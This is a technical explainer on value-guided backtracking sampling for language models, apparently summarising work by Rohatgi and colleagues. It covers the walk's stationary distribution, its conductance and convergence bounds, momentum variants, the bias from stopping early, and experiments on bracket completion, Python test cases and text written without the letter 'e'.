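Estimates that get worse with the remaining length are more of a problem. In the earlier example of a rule for 1,000-token responses, each token independently has a 1% chance of a violation. If V̂ is 1 for every partial response that has not yet broken the rule, as with a grammar mask, then κ is very large, because the true value of a short partial response is close to 1 in 23,000. The extensions have a total weight of 0.99 and the parent has weight 1, so the walk is slightly more likely to delete a token than to add one. This small bias keeps the walk below 100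 tokens almost two-thirds of the time. The leaves hold one part in 4.6 million of the stationary probability, compared with one in 2,000 for exact values.

Rohatgi and colleagues use a simple correction when they ask a model to avoid the letter "e". They multiply the mask's estimate by a constant α < 1 for each token still to be written, so that V̂(s) = α^(H−h) for a partial response of h tokens with no violation. The constant has no effect on next-token reweighting, because all extensions of s have the same length. In VGB it controls how often the walk deletes. A good α is roughly the chance that the next token obeys the rule. (The paper describes it as the chance that the model errs, but the value falls by a factor of the chance of not erring.)

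For the 1% rule, α = 0.99 gives the exact values. If α is 0.98, the estimates for short responses are far too low, and the walk spends more time near the leaves, which now have 1/198 of the mass, ten times as much as with exact values. But the empty response has only one part in five million, so the walk very rarely replaces its first token. The larger share of complete responses is therefore of little use, because nearly all of them in a given run have the same opening.

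A better way to raise the leaves' share is to make the walk stay longer at complete responses by giving each leaf an extra edge back to itself. Rohatgi and colleagues attribute this idea to Hayes and Sinclair. If that edge weighs 2H − 2 times as much as the leaf's ordinary edge, then with exact values the leaves hold half of the total mass. The masses of all complete responses grow by the same factor, so the distribution over complete responses is still π*.

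### What the result requires

The scores of complete responses must be exact, at least up to a common factor. The derivation gives each complete response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)V̂(y), so if V̂(y) is an estimate, its errors remain in the output distribution. Exact scores are easy to get when a program can check the rule, but not when the scores come from a learned model of human preferences and the aim is to match the preferences themselves.

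The estimate must also be positive at every partial response that can lead to a response with a positive tilt. If V̂(0) = 0 in the toy case, the walk never visits 0, so it can't reach 00. It produces 10 and 11 with probability 1/2 each, which is a total variation distance of 1/3 from the target. A sampler limited to the 10 most probable tokens at each step can have the same problem, because it in effect gives every other token an estimate of zero.

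The opposite mistake, a positive estimate at a partial response with no permitted completion, does not affect the distribution over complete responses. The walk can enter such a dead end but can leave only by deleting tokens. Dead ends take up some of the stationary probability, which lowers the total probability of complete responses.

Complete responses can have different lengths, because the derivation uses only the fact that a leaf has a single edge. But if the lengths differ, the parent's weight has to be exactly V̂(s), not a multiple of it. If we doubled the parent's weight everywhere, the edge weights would shrink by an extra factor of two with each additional token, and the walk would favour short responses. When all complete responses have the same length, the accumulated factor is the same for all of them and cancels.

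A very small positive estimate satisfies the requirement, but the walk may then need an impractical number of steps. Suppose V̂(0) is one in a million in the toy case and the other estimates are exact. The stationary distribution still gives the three permitted responses equal probability. But the edge between the empty response and 0 has a weight of only one in two million, so at stationarity the walk goes from the empty response to 0 about once in ten million steps. If a walk of a thousand steps returned a complete response, that response would almost certainly be 10 or 11, just as if the estimate were zero.

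## How long the walk takes to converge

The walk in the last example is slow because it rarely crosses one edge. Such bottlenecks determine how fast a Markov chain converges. If every value estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, no bottleneck in the generation tree can be very narrow, and the walk converges in on the order of H² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

A walk that stops too early gives biased responses. In the toy case with swapped estimates, next-token reweighting writes 00 with probability 2/3, while the target probability is 1/3. If we start VGB at the empty response and stop it after a fixed number of steps, we get:

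| Steps | Probability that the response is complete | Probability that a complete response is 00 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Even the two-step walk is less biased than next-token reweighting, because it often deletes an opening 0 before adding the second token. In the long run, each step removes about 13% of the remaining error.

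### Conductance

To measure a bottleneck, take a set S of states and suppose that the walk is somewhere in S, distributed as it would be at stationarity. The chance that it leaves S on its next step is

Φ(S) = ( sum of μ(u) P(u→v) over u in S and v outside S ) / μ(S).

The conductance Φ of the chain is the smallest value of Φ(S) among sets with at most half of the stationary probability.

In the toy walk with swapped estimates, the narrowest bottleneck is around the set {1, 10, 11}. The only way out is the edge from 1 to the empty response, which has weight 1/4, and the three nodes have a total mass of 5/4. Since the walk stays put half the time, it leaves this set with probability (1/4)/(2 × 5/4) = 1/10 per step. This probability is the walk's conductance. With exact values, the conductance is 1/6.

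### The narrowest bottleneck in the tree

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB's conductance is at least 1/(4κ²H), following Sinclair and Jerrum's argument for the original walk.

We only need to check connected sets that don't contain the root. If a set with at most half of the probability contains the root, its complement has at least as much probability and the same flow across the boundary, so the complement's Φ is no higher. If a set consists of several disconnected pieces, its Φ is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one piece has a Φ no higher than the whole set's.

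A connected set without the root has a highest node v, and the rest of the set lies below v. The walk can leave through the edge above v, which has weight

π_ref(v) V̂(v) ≥ π_ref(v) V(v) / κ = Z π*(v) / κ,

where π*(v) is the probability that a response from the target begins with v. To bound the mass of the set, we add up the edges in the subtree below v, together with the edge above it. At each length, these edges have a total weight of at most κZπ*(v). There are at most H lengths, and each edge counts towards the masses of at most two nodes, so the set's mass is at most 2κHZπ*(v). The pauses halve the chance of leaving, and therefore

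Φ ≥ ( Zπ*(v)/κ ) / ( 2 × 2κHZπ*(v) ) = 1/(4κ²H).

The probability π*(v) cancels, so a subtree that is unlikely under the target doesn't slow the walk down. The edge above it has a small weight, but the subtree also has little mass. The factor κ² covers the worst case, in which V̂ is too low by a factor of κ at v and too high by the same factor at every node below it.

### From conductance to a number of steps

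A chain that leaves every set at a rate of at least Φ can still wander back and forth, so it may need about 1/Φ² steps to converge instead of 1/Φ. The standard result uses the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative error of the walk's probabilities, weighted by the stationary distribution. After t steps from a state z, it is at most a constant times

exp(−Φ²t/2) / μ(z).

VGB starts at the empty response, whose stationary probability is at least 1/(2κ²H). The walk therefore needs about 32κ⁴H² steps times a logarithm that depends on H, κ and the desired accuracy.

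The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes that the scores of complete responses are exact and that every other estimate is within a factor of κ. After a number of steps of order H²κ⁴ log(1/δ), again ignoring logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8κH). Conditional on the walk being at a complete response, the distribution of that response is within total variation distance δ of π*. For a KL-regularised objective and a vocabulary small enough to enumerate, a similar number of steps brings the score within βδ of the best possible.

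Extra computation cannot remove the bias that value estimates introduce into next-token reweighting, whereas halving δ in VGB only adds a fixed number of steps. The estimates can also be quite rough. An error factor of 1.1 multiplies the bound by about 1.5, and an error factor of 2 multiplies it by 16.

*Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^(1/3))) Time* (2026), which uses the Sinclair–Jerrum walk in an algorithm for counting independent sets in bipartite graphs, has the same 32κ⁴H² in its bound. The bound also depends on where the walk starts. *High-Temperature Gibbs States are Unentangled and Efficiently Preparable* (2024) uses a related walk to prepare quantum states and gives a bound of order n³ for a tree of depth n. The extra factor of n arises because the analysis allows any starting node, and a single leaf can have exponentially small stationary probability, so log(1/μ(z)) can be as large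 as n.

The proof's constants are very pessimistic. For H = 100, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, they give about 11 million steps for a single run. In the toy walk, the standard lower bound on the convergence rate, Φ²/2, is 0.5% per step, while the actual rate is 13%.

The method of canonical paths, which assigns a route to every pair of states and bounds the traffic over each transition, also improves the dependence on κ. *Weakly interacting fermionic Gibbs states are Gaussian mixtures and classically simulable* (2026) uses it for a similar walk, with the unique path in the tree as the route. For VGB, no route is longer than 2H, so the standard inequality gives a convergence rate of at least Φ_min/(2H), where Φ_min = 1/(4κ²H) is the bound for subtrees derived above. The number of steps is therefore of order κ²H², not κ⁴H².

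The walk in that paper also has simpler moves. In language-model terms, it proposes either deleting the last token or adding one drawn from π_ref, then accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing the value estimates of the two partial responses. The reference model's probability cancels in detailed balance, so a step needs neither a sum over the vocabulary nor the rough estimates of κ and C_step that VGB's rejection sampler requires. The walk is still slow when the target needs tokens that the reference model rarely proposes.

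### Why H², and sometimes H³

With exact values, VGB adds and deletes tokens equally often between the root and the leaves, so the length of the response follows a symmetric random walk. The walk takes an average of 2H² steps, including pauses, to first reach length H, or 20,000 steps for 100 tokens. Only the length needs time to converge in this case. At any step, if a walk that started at the root has h tokens, those tokens follow exactly the target's distribution over the first h tokens.

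The basic algorithm takes about H³ steps to produce a complete response, because each run takes about H² steps and ends at a leaf with a probability of order 1/H. The extra edge from each leaf back to itself, described earlier, reduces the total to about H². If that edge weighs 2H − 2 times as much as the leaf's ordinary edge, it at most doubles the bound on a subtree's mass. This at most halves the bound on the conductance and at most quadruples the bound on the time for one run. A converged run then ends at a complete response with probability at least about 1/(1 + κ), so a few runs are enough to produce one.

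Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that H² may be a fundamental barrier for algorithms like VGB, which is consistent with Golowich and colleagues' later lower bound of nearly H² value queries. Using blocks of ten tokens still reduces H² by a factor of 100, though each step requires more computation.

The walk can converge quickly to a distribution that gives complete responses almost no probability. This happens in the earlier example of 1,000-token responses with a 1% chance of a violation at each token. The grammar mask's error factor is so large that the theorem's bound is useless, but the walk's conductance is about 1/400, ten times higher than with exact values. The conductance is higher because the weight of the edges falls with length and no subtree has much mass.

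### Estimates that are accurate on average

A learned value network may be badly wrong on a few unusual texts, and κ is then huge even if those texts hardly matter. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem under a weaker condition. At every length h, including H, it requires that

- the average of V̂(s)/V(s) is at most κ, and
- the average of V(s)/V̂(s) is at most κ,

where s is the first h tokens of a response drawn from π*. For example, suppose V̂ is a million times too high on a branch that the target enters once in ten million responses, and exact elsewhere. The largest error factor is a million, but the averages are at most about 1.1. The scores of complete responses can be estimates too.

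The guarantee is also weaker. VGB runs for a number of steps of order H⁵κ⁶/δ⁴, again ignoring logarithms, and returns its state at a randomly chosen step. With probability at least 1 − δ, a response y drawn from the target then satisfies

π*(y) / π̂(y) ≤ 48Hκ²/δ,

where π̂(y) is the probability that VGB returns y. This is a guarantee of coverage: VGB doesn't make typical responses from the target too rare by more than this factor. It doesn't make the two distributions close. For H = 100, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 58,000.

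Coverage is enough if the aim is to find one response with a high reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, Rohatgi and colleagues show that drawing many responses from VGB and keeping the best one comes close to the average reward of π*. The number of draws is the coverage factor times a logarithm. (Their statement of this result uses the reciprocal of the factor, but the proof requires the factor itself.) In the same example, coming within 0.2 of π*'s average reward takes about 134,000 runs of VGB, each with a bound of more than 10¹⁴ steps. The theorem is useful for showing that the number of steps grows polynomially with H, not for choosing how many steps to run. Rohatgi and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the exponents.

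The proof uses local stationarity, which requires the walk to settle only within well-connected parts of the tree. It cannot use conductance, because a branch whose value is badly underestimated may be almost cut off from the rest, and the walk can then take a long time to converge over the whole tree.

Once the walk has converged, the ratio of its current probability to its stationary probability is 1 at every node. Each step reduces the χ² divergence by an amount that depends on how much this ratio differs between the two ends of each edge, weighted by the flow through the edge. The divergence starts below 2κ²H and cannot become negative, so these differences can't stay large for long. At a typical step of a long run, the ratio is nearly equal at the two ends of every edge with substantial flow.

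The ratio at the empty response is always at least 1, because the walk starts there and pauses half the time. So if every edge on the path from the empty response to a complete response has enough flow, the ratio at the complete response is at least 1/2. Rohatgi and colleagues call a node bad if the edge above it is too light compared with the weight of the leaves below it. The condition on the averages ensures that responses drawn from the target rarely pass through a bad node.

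### Accuracy conditions that are too weak

This condition on the averages is still unusual in machine learning. Rohatgi and colleagues show that three more familiar conditions are not enough, using examples with binary strings in which the estimates hide a sequence.

**Average ratios under π_ref.** Suppose the reference model writes 40 random bits, and the tilt is zero unless the first 20 are all 0. Among the strings that start this way, one secret string has a tilt slightly above 1, and every other string has a tilt of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The target then writes the secret string about half the time. Suppose also that V̂ is exact for the first 20 bits and equals 2⁻²⁰ for every continuation after that, so it contains no information about the secret. The reference model very rarely writes 20 zeros followed by part of the secret string, so the average of V/V̂ under π_ref exceeds 1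 by only about one in a million. Yet for some choice of the secret string, a sampler that has only these estimates has no better than a one-in-a-million chance of writing it.

If the rule permits only one secret 40-bit string, an estimate that is 0 for the first 20 bits and exact afterwards has an additive error of at most 2⁻²⁰. But a sampler gets only zeros from this estimate until it has generated the correct first 20 bits by chance.

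An additive error can be harmless if it is small compared with Z, which is only 2⁻⁴⁰ in this example. If every estimate is within εZ of the true value, adding εZ to each one makes them satisfy the condition on the averages with κ = 1 + 2ε. The new estimates are never too low, and under π_ref they are too high by at most 2εZ on average, so their average relative error under π* is at most 2ε. This correction requires knowing Z approximately.

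For a KL-regularised objective, one might train a network to predict Q = β log V and measure its mean squared error. In the third example, the reference model almost always starts with 1 and then writes random bits. The target starts with 0 half the time, and after a 0, it almost always follows a secret sequence. The estimate Q̂ is exact for responses that start with 1. If a response starts with 0, Q̂ gives every partial response the value it would have if it had followed the secret sequence so far.

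Q̂ is therefore wrong only on texts that start with 0 and then depart from the sequence, which are rare under both distributions. For H = 100, its root-mean-square error is at most 0.001 under the target and even smaller under the reference model, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Q̂ does not depend on the secret sequence, so a sampler that relies on it can find that sequence only by luck. The squared error does not reveal this problem because β is very small here, so a moderate error in Q becomes an enormous factor in V = exp(Q/β).

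The samplers in this last result cannot look up the true reward of a complete response. Rohatgi and colleagues expect that samplers that could would still need too many queries to find the sequence, but they do not prove this.

### What regression can provide

Ordinary regression on labels from the reference model's samples minimises the squared error of V̂ under π_ref. This loss measures additive error averaged over the wrong distribution, so a low test loss doesn't imply that either theorem applies. If one in a thousand of the reference model's samples satisfies a rule, a network that always predicts 0 has a mean absolute error of 0.001 but is useless for guidance.

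The guarantee is stronger when success is common. Suppose the tilt is 0 or 1, Z = 0.3, and the estimates for partial responses have a mean absolute error of 0.03 under π_ref at every length. Since π*(s) = π_ref(s)V(s)/Z, dividing a mean error under π_ref by Z gives a mean relative error under π*. If we add 0.1 to each of these estimates, the average of V̂/V under π* is at most 1 + 0.13/0.3 ≈ 1.4. The average of V/V̂ is at most 1 + 0.03/(0.1 × 0.3) = 2, because no estimate is now below 0.1. If complete responses keep their exact scores, the second theorem then applies with κ = 2. With Z = 0.001 and the same error, both bounds are above 100, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

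The choice of training texts can also help. Zhou and colleagues use the guided sampler to write the beginnings of their training responses, so that the network is accurate on texts closer to those the target produces. This addresses the mismatch in the first example but not the others. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open which training methods would meet their conditions.

### Momentum

VGB spends much of its time reversing direction, because it deletes tokens about as often as it adds them. Hayes and Sinclair reduced this waste in the original Sinclair–Jerrum walk by lifting the chain, which means splitting each state into several copies so that the current copy records something about the walk's past. Their version has two copies of every node, one for a walk heading down the tree and one for a walk heading up.

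The walk keeps its direction at s unless V̂(s) differs from W(s), the average estimate one token later. If V̂(s) is larger, more probability flows down into s than can continue below it, so a walk heading down turns round at s with probability 1 − W(s)/V̂(s). If W(s) is larger, a walk heading up turns round at s with probability 1 − V̂(s)/W(s). The stationary distribution over complete responses is still π*.

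With exact values, this walk goes straight down to a leaf and straight back up. With errors of 10%, the walk in the three-letter example turns round early only about once in 42 steps on the way down. With a relative error of ε, it travels about 1/ε tokens between turns. A random walk made of such stretches needs about (εH)² of them to cover the length of the tree, which takes about εH² steps in total. This agrees with the convergence time Rohatgi and colleagues give for the lifted walk, though the time can't fall below H however small ε is. They also report that momentum cut the number of queries in an experiment by nearly a factor of ten.

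The lifted walk violates detailed balance, so the usual link between conductance and convergence for reversible chains doesn't apply. Vucelja (2014), in *Lifting*, reviews such chains and reports that lifting can reduce the convergence time to, at best, its square root. Going from H² to H achieves that reduction, but it requires errors of order 1/H. If the error stays at 10% as responses get longer, momentum speeds up convergence by only a constant factor.

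### Searching for a single answer

A sampler does not need to converge if any correct answer is acceptable. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study how to reach a given target state with the fewest generated states on average, when the algorithm can resume from any state it has already seen. Their setting is a simpler form of the one in *Markov Chains with Rewinding* (2026), where the algorithm may see only part of each state. VGB fits this model because deleting a token amounts to resuming from an earlier partial response.

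Let OPT(x) be the smallest expected number of further states needed from x. The optimal algorithm keeps one current state, generates a successor, and moves there if the successor has a lower OPT. Otherwise it discards the successor and tries again. The generated states form a central path with single discarded nodes attached, which is the "caterpillar" of the paper's title. The algorithm never needs to return to an older state, because having a set of states to choose from is no better than having only the best one.

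Like token-by-token sampling with exact values, this search can be exponentially faster than drawing whole responses.

This result covers speed but not the distribution of answers. In the toy case, if any permitted response counts as success, OPT is 2 at node 0, 1 at node 1 and 2.5 at the empty response. The search therefore keeps whichever first token it draws, so it produces 00 half the time and uses an average of 2.5 tokens per response. Next-token reweighting with exact values uses 8/3 tokens on average but samples the responses in the correct proportions.

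The optimality theorem also requires exact values of OPT. Azarmehr and colleagues show that a modified search remains efficient if each estimate has independent random noise that averages out over repeated queries. A trained network normally repeats the same error each time it scores the same text, so its errors don't average out. If an adversary chooses the errors, the search can need exponentially many steps even when the estimates are within a factor of 1 ± ε.

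VGB can tolerate constant-factor errors because it uses the value V instead of OPT. In the adversarial example, OPT is proportional to the distance from the target state, so when that distance is long, a small relative error can mask the effect of many wrong steps. When a rule permits only one string of random bits, V doubles with every correct bit and drops to zero after a wrong one, so any estimate within a constant factor of V also drops to zero immediately after a wrong bit.

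Azarmehr and colleagues also tested a practical version with GPT-4. On the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, it solved 81% of 100 puzzles using 15,300 tokens on average, with a puzzle counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores many partial solutions level by level, solved 74% using 19,200 tokens. On 20 small crosswords, the practical version solved three and a shortened version of Tree of Thoughts solved one. To guard against bad estimates, the practical version can return to any earlier state, favoring those that the language model rates as promising, so these experiments do not test the optimal algorithm.

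## Stopping at the first complete response, and the experiments

In the published experiments with VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk the first time it reaches a complete response and return that response, rather than running the walk until it converges. The theorem's constants call for millions of steps per run to converge, and most runs would then end at an incomplete response. Azarmehr and colleagues also describe VGB as a process that continues until it reaches a target state. With exact values, reaching a complete response takes H² moves on average, or 10,000 for 100 tokens. The walk no longer needs its pauses, since they don't affect which complete response it reaches first.

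The first complete response does not follow the stationary distribution, so the earlier guarantees don't cover it. Rohatgi and colleagues say only that stopping early can bias the output and that measuring the trade-off is an interesting question. The calculations below are not in their paper. They use only the edge weights f(v) = π_ref(v)V̂(v) from the derivation of the stationary distribution.

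### The distribution of the first complete response

A random walk on a weighted tree behaves like current in an electrical circuit. Each edge is a wire whose conductance is the edge's weight, and current enters at the root and exits at the leaves. The share of the current that exits at a given leaf equals the probability that the walk reaches that leaf before any other. At each node, the current divides among the branches in proportion to their effective conductances to the leaves.

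Two rules give these conductances. Wires side by side add, and two wires in series with conductances f and c act like one wire with conductance fc/(f + c). Let g(s) be the conductance of the whole branch that starts with the edge above s. For a complete response, g(y) = f(y). For a partial response, let c(s) be the sum of g(sa) over all next tokens a, and then

g(s) = f(s) c(s) / (f(s) + c(s)).

The same formula follows from the walk. Suppose the walk has just arrived at s from its parent. It may revisit s several times, but eventually it either returns to the parent, with weight f(s), or reaches a leaf below s, with weight c(s). It therefore reaches a leaf first with probability c(s)/(f(s) + c(s)). The walk moves from the parent to s with weight f(s), and multiplying this weight by that probability gives g(s). If the walk returns to the parent before reaching a leaf, its next step has the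 same weights as before, so the proportions don't change.

In the toy case with swapped estimates, V̂(0) = 1 and V̂(1) = 1/2. The edge above 0 has weight 1/2 and the permitted leaf below it has weight 1/4, so this branch has conductance (1/2 × 1/4)/(3/4) = 1/6. The edge above 1 has weight 1/4 and its two leaves have a total weight of 1/2, which also gives 1/6. The walk's first complete response is therefore equally likely to begin with 0 or 1:

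| Method, with swapped estimates | 00 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| next-token reweighting | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| VGB, first complete response | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| target | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Stopping early halves the error of next-token reweighting here but doesn't remove it.

To see what happens in longer responses, divide the conductances at s by π_ref(s). Write G(s) for g(s)/π_ref(s) and U(s) for the average of G(sa) over the reference model's next tokens. Then G(y) = τ(y) for a complete response, and for a partial one

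1/G(s) = 1/V̂(s) + 1/U(s).

The walk chooses among the extensions of s in proportion to π_ref(a | s)G(sa). It therefore samples from the same distribution as next-token reweighting with G in place of V̂. The walk doesn't need to compute G, because it produces these proportions by trial and error.

When the value estimates are exact, G(s) = V(s)/(k + 1), where k is the number of tokens still to come. This is true for complete responses, where k = 0. If it is true for every one-token extension of s, then U(s) = V(s)/k, and the formula gives 1/G(s) = (1 + k)/V(s), so it is true for s as well. All extensions of s have the same k, so the factor 1/(k + 1) cancels when the sampler normalises, and the first complete response is an exact sample from π*.

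### How much bias remains

The formula also shows why most errors in V̂ matter less than they do in next-token reweighting. When k tokens remain, the estimate at s contributes only about 1/(k + 1) of the value of 1/G(s). The rest comes from later estimates and, at the leaves, from the exact tilt.

In the three-letter example, where the estimate is 10% too high after every a, next-token reweighting raises the odds of an a by 10% at every step except the last. The first-leaf walk raises them by 4.8% for the second-to-last letter, but by less than 1% when ten or more letters remain. Adding up the KL divergences of all the steps shows that the walk's total variation distance from the target is at most 0.02 for every response length. For next-token reweighting, the distance was 0.19 at 100 letters and 0.98 at 10,000.

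The walk also recovers most of the reward lost when guidance comes one token late. In that example, next-token reweighting earned an average reward of 0.50, while exact values would earn 0.73. For 100 bits, the first-leaf walk earns about 0.72, and most of the remaining loss comes from the last few bits.

A general bound follows if every estimate for a partial response is within a factor κ of the true value and the scores of complete responses are exact. By induction, G(s) is then within a factor κ of V(s)/(k + 1). Following the errors along a response shows that the first-leaf walk makes no response rarer than under π* by more than a factor of

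κ × H^(κ² − 1).

For κ = 1.1, the bound is a factor of 2.9 at H = 100 and 7.6 at H = 10,000. The same reasoning gives a factor of about 160 million for next-token reweighting at κ = 1.1 and H = 100. The bound is much weaker when the value estimates are rough, reaching two million at κ = 2 and H = 100. Running the walk to convergence has no such limit.

Responses of different lengths cause a separate problem, even when the values are exact. Suppose the reference model either stops after one token or writes eleven, with probability 1/2 each, and every response has tilt 1. The short branch has G = 1, while the long one has G = 1/11 after its first token. The first complete response is therefore the short one 11 times in 12, because the walk has many chances to turn back on the long branch but stops as soon as it enters the short one. The stationary distribution doesn't have this bias. Rohatgi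 and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the response length in all their experiments and treating the end-of-text marker as an ordinary token. Padding short responses to length H with filler tokens would also work.

A developer who wants less bias can let the walk continue past the first complete response and return a later one. In the toy case, the second complete response is 00 with probability 5/12 and the third is 00 with probability 3/8, so the remaining error halves each time. The error shrinks more slowly for long responses, because consecutive complete responses often differ only in their last few tokens.

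### Drawing 32 candidate tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues use a second shortcut for language models with large vocabularies. With their model, an exact step of VGB would need about 150,000 value estimates. Instead, they draw 32 candidate tokens from π_ref, weight each by its value estimate, and weight the parent by 32 times V̂(s). They then sample the move from these 33 options in proportion to their weights. As the number of candidates grows, the probabilities approach those of an exact step.

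With only 32 candidates, the walk deletes too often when few tokens are acceptable. For example, suppose 1% of the reference model's next tokens obey a rule, and an exact step would delete half the time. All 32 candidates break the rule 72% of the time, and the walk then has to delete. Overall, it deletes 79% of the time. The propose-and-accept walk described earlier would avoid this error because it satisfies detailed balance with just one candidate.

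In the experiments, next-token reweighting also draws 32 candidates when the vocabulary is large, so both methods are approximate in that case. When the scores of complete responses are exact, next-token reweighting can also reach a point where every continuation has value zero. Rohatgi and colleagues then restart it from the empty response or, in one task, draw more candidates.

### Two synthetic tasks

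The first experiment repeats the three-letter example with trained value estimates. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small network for each response length on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 samples from the reference model, and tested responses of 5 to 10 letters. Only 1.7% of ten-letter samples avoid the letter c, so 500 samples contain about nine successes.

The experiment used 10 × 2^H responses from each method, with exact scores for complete responses, to measure the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the target. VGB had a lower divergence than next-token reweighting, and its advantage grew with length. Even an exact sampler would have a measured divergence of about 0.05 with this many responses, because the observed frequencies fluctuate. The number of steps VGB needed grew roughly as H² with 10,000 training samples and possibly faster with fewer.

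The second task makes some values much harder to learn than others. The reference model writes blocks of four or five bits. All but the last bit in each block are random, and the last is their parity, which is 1 if they include an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A string is permitted if every block ends in 0. The last bit shows whether a block succeeded, but the second-to-last bit already determines it. Judging that bit requires computing the parity of all the random bits, which is hard for neural networks to learn.

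The trained networks did learn the easy positions first. At that stage, next-token reweighting has to choose the deciding bit of each block at random. Its chance of getting every block right is 1 in 256 for a string of eight blocks and 1 in 1,024 for ten. VGB can detect that a block has ended in 1, go back and try again.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested strings of 32 to 50 bits and drew 100 responses from each method at several stages of training. After the earliest stages, VGB found permitted strings in fewer steps and less wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks. Neither convergence theorem covers this case, because after a wrong deciding bit the true value is zero but the estimate is still positive, which makes the error factor infinite. These positions are dead ends, and they only slow the walk.

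By design, the task isolates the kind of error that deletion should correct. It provides little evidence of how common such errors are in value networks trained for ordinary text.

### Completing brackets

The most detailed comparison uses a small transformer trained from scratch to write balanced strings of 32 brackets. In its training data, 80% of the brackets were square and 20% were round. Rohatgi and colleagues then had it complete a string whose first half contained only round brackets, which was rare in the training data. They trained value networks on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 completions from each method. Here the scores of complete responses were learned too, so every method could return wrong answers.

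A "step" in the table below is one move of the walk or one generated token, including tokens in candidates that the method discards. "Best of 8" chooses the highest-valued of eight candidates at each step.

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| next-token reweighting | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
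| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| best of 8, single tokens | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| best of 16, blocks of 4 tokens | 90.2% | 53 | 272 |
| best of 32, blocks of 16 tokens | 58.4% | 130 | 544 |
| block rejection sampling, 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 69.3% | 132 | 544 |

No setting of the block methods matched VGB on both accuracy and variety. Choosing the best of several short blocks was accurate but kept returning the same answers, while longer blocks gave more variety but more mistakes. Compared with next-token reweighting, VGB produced about 1,060 more correct completions but only five more distinct ones, so its gain over that method is mainly in accuracy.

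If a program can check the finished answer, as it can for brackets, next-token reweighting can be rerun until it succeeds. This would take about 29 steps per correct answer, compared with about 420 for VGB. Sampling whole responses from the reference model until one passes the check would take about 600 steps and give exact samples from the target. VGB is therefore useful here when the distribution of the answers matters, or when no reliable final check is available.

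In a second experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues measured the distribution directly, using exact scores for complete responses and 12 beginnings that the reference model completed correctly between 1% and 10% of the time. They compared how often each position held an opening bracket with the frequencies in correct samples from the reference model. VGB had a smaller error than next-token reweighting for all 12 beginnings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. VGB took 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for sampling whole responses until one was correct, although the latter was faster for two of the beginnings.

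This measure ignores the type of bracket and how positions depend on each other, so two different distributions could have the same score. The result still supports the claim that deletion reduces bias in a language model with learned values. The saving over exact sampling was only about a third because the responses were short and the reference model succeeded fairly often.

Next-token reweighting often made its mistakes early. In one set of completions, the first irreparable error most often came at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 positions. The average value estimate fell soon afterwards, so a walk could detect many errors well before the end.

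### What momentum costs in accuracy

The momentum version, which keeps moving in the same direction until the value estimates cause it to change direction, used a fifth as many steps as VGB and gave slightly more correct answers. But its distributional error over the 12 beginnings was about the same as next-token reweighting's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off between sampling speed and accuracy.

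Early stopping can explain much of this. If the momentum walk follows the turning rule given earlier, the same kind of calculation for its first complete response gives

1/G(s) = 1/U(s) + max(0, 1/V̂(s) − 1/W(s)),

where W(s) is again the average estimate one token later. With exact values the last term is zero, so G = V and the output is exact. But when the estimates are slightly wrong, this walk turns back so seldom that it has little opportunity to correct them before it reaches a leaf. In the three-letter example with errors of 10%, each method raises the odds of an a by the following amounts:

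| Letters still to come | Next-token reweighting | Momentum, first complete response | VGB, first complete response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

For responses as short as those in the bracket task, momentum leaves nearly half of the bias in place. Some of the steps it skips by stopping early would have removed bias.

### Test cases for Python code

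The remaining experiments use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters, and responses of 32 tokens. In the first, the model writes a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The value network has a single layer of eight neurons. Its input is the language model's internal activations, averaged over the tokens written so far. Rohatgi and colleagues trained it on responses to 50,000 prompts.

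The experiment compared valid samples from the reference model with 1,000 valid test cases drawn from each method using exact scores at the last position. VGB matched the distribution of list lengths better, with an average error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for next-token reweighting, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods produced about the same share of distinct lists, 37.4% and 37.0%. Next-token reweighting was slightly closer to the target on the types of object in the lists, but the difference was within the noise.

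Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that some list lengths are harder to write correctly than others, which would bias a sampler that can't go back. Only one of the three measures showed an advantage, so the evidence for one is modest.

The advantage also depends on the value network's input. VGB was more accurate than next-token reweighting when the network received activations averaged over the whole response, but the benefit disappeared when it received only the activations at the last token. Those last-token activations could in principle summarise everything written so far, but Rohatgi and colleagues think that in practice they mostly reflect recent tokens. If so, the network may fail to detect an earlier mistake, and its value estimates then won't make the walk more likely to go back to it.

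### Sentences without the letter "e"

The last task needs no trained value network. The model has to write a one-sentence story without using the letter "e" or ending early, and only 6 of 10,000 unguided responses met both conditions. As described earlier, the value estimate is a mask multiplied by α once for each token still to be written, so next-token reweighting is just masking.

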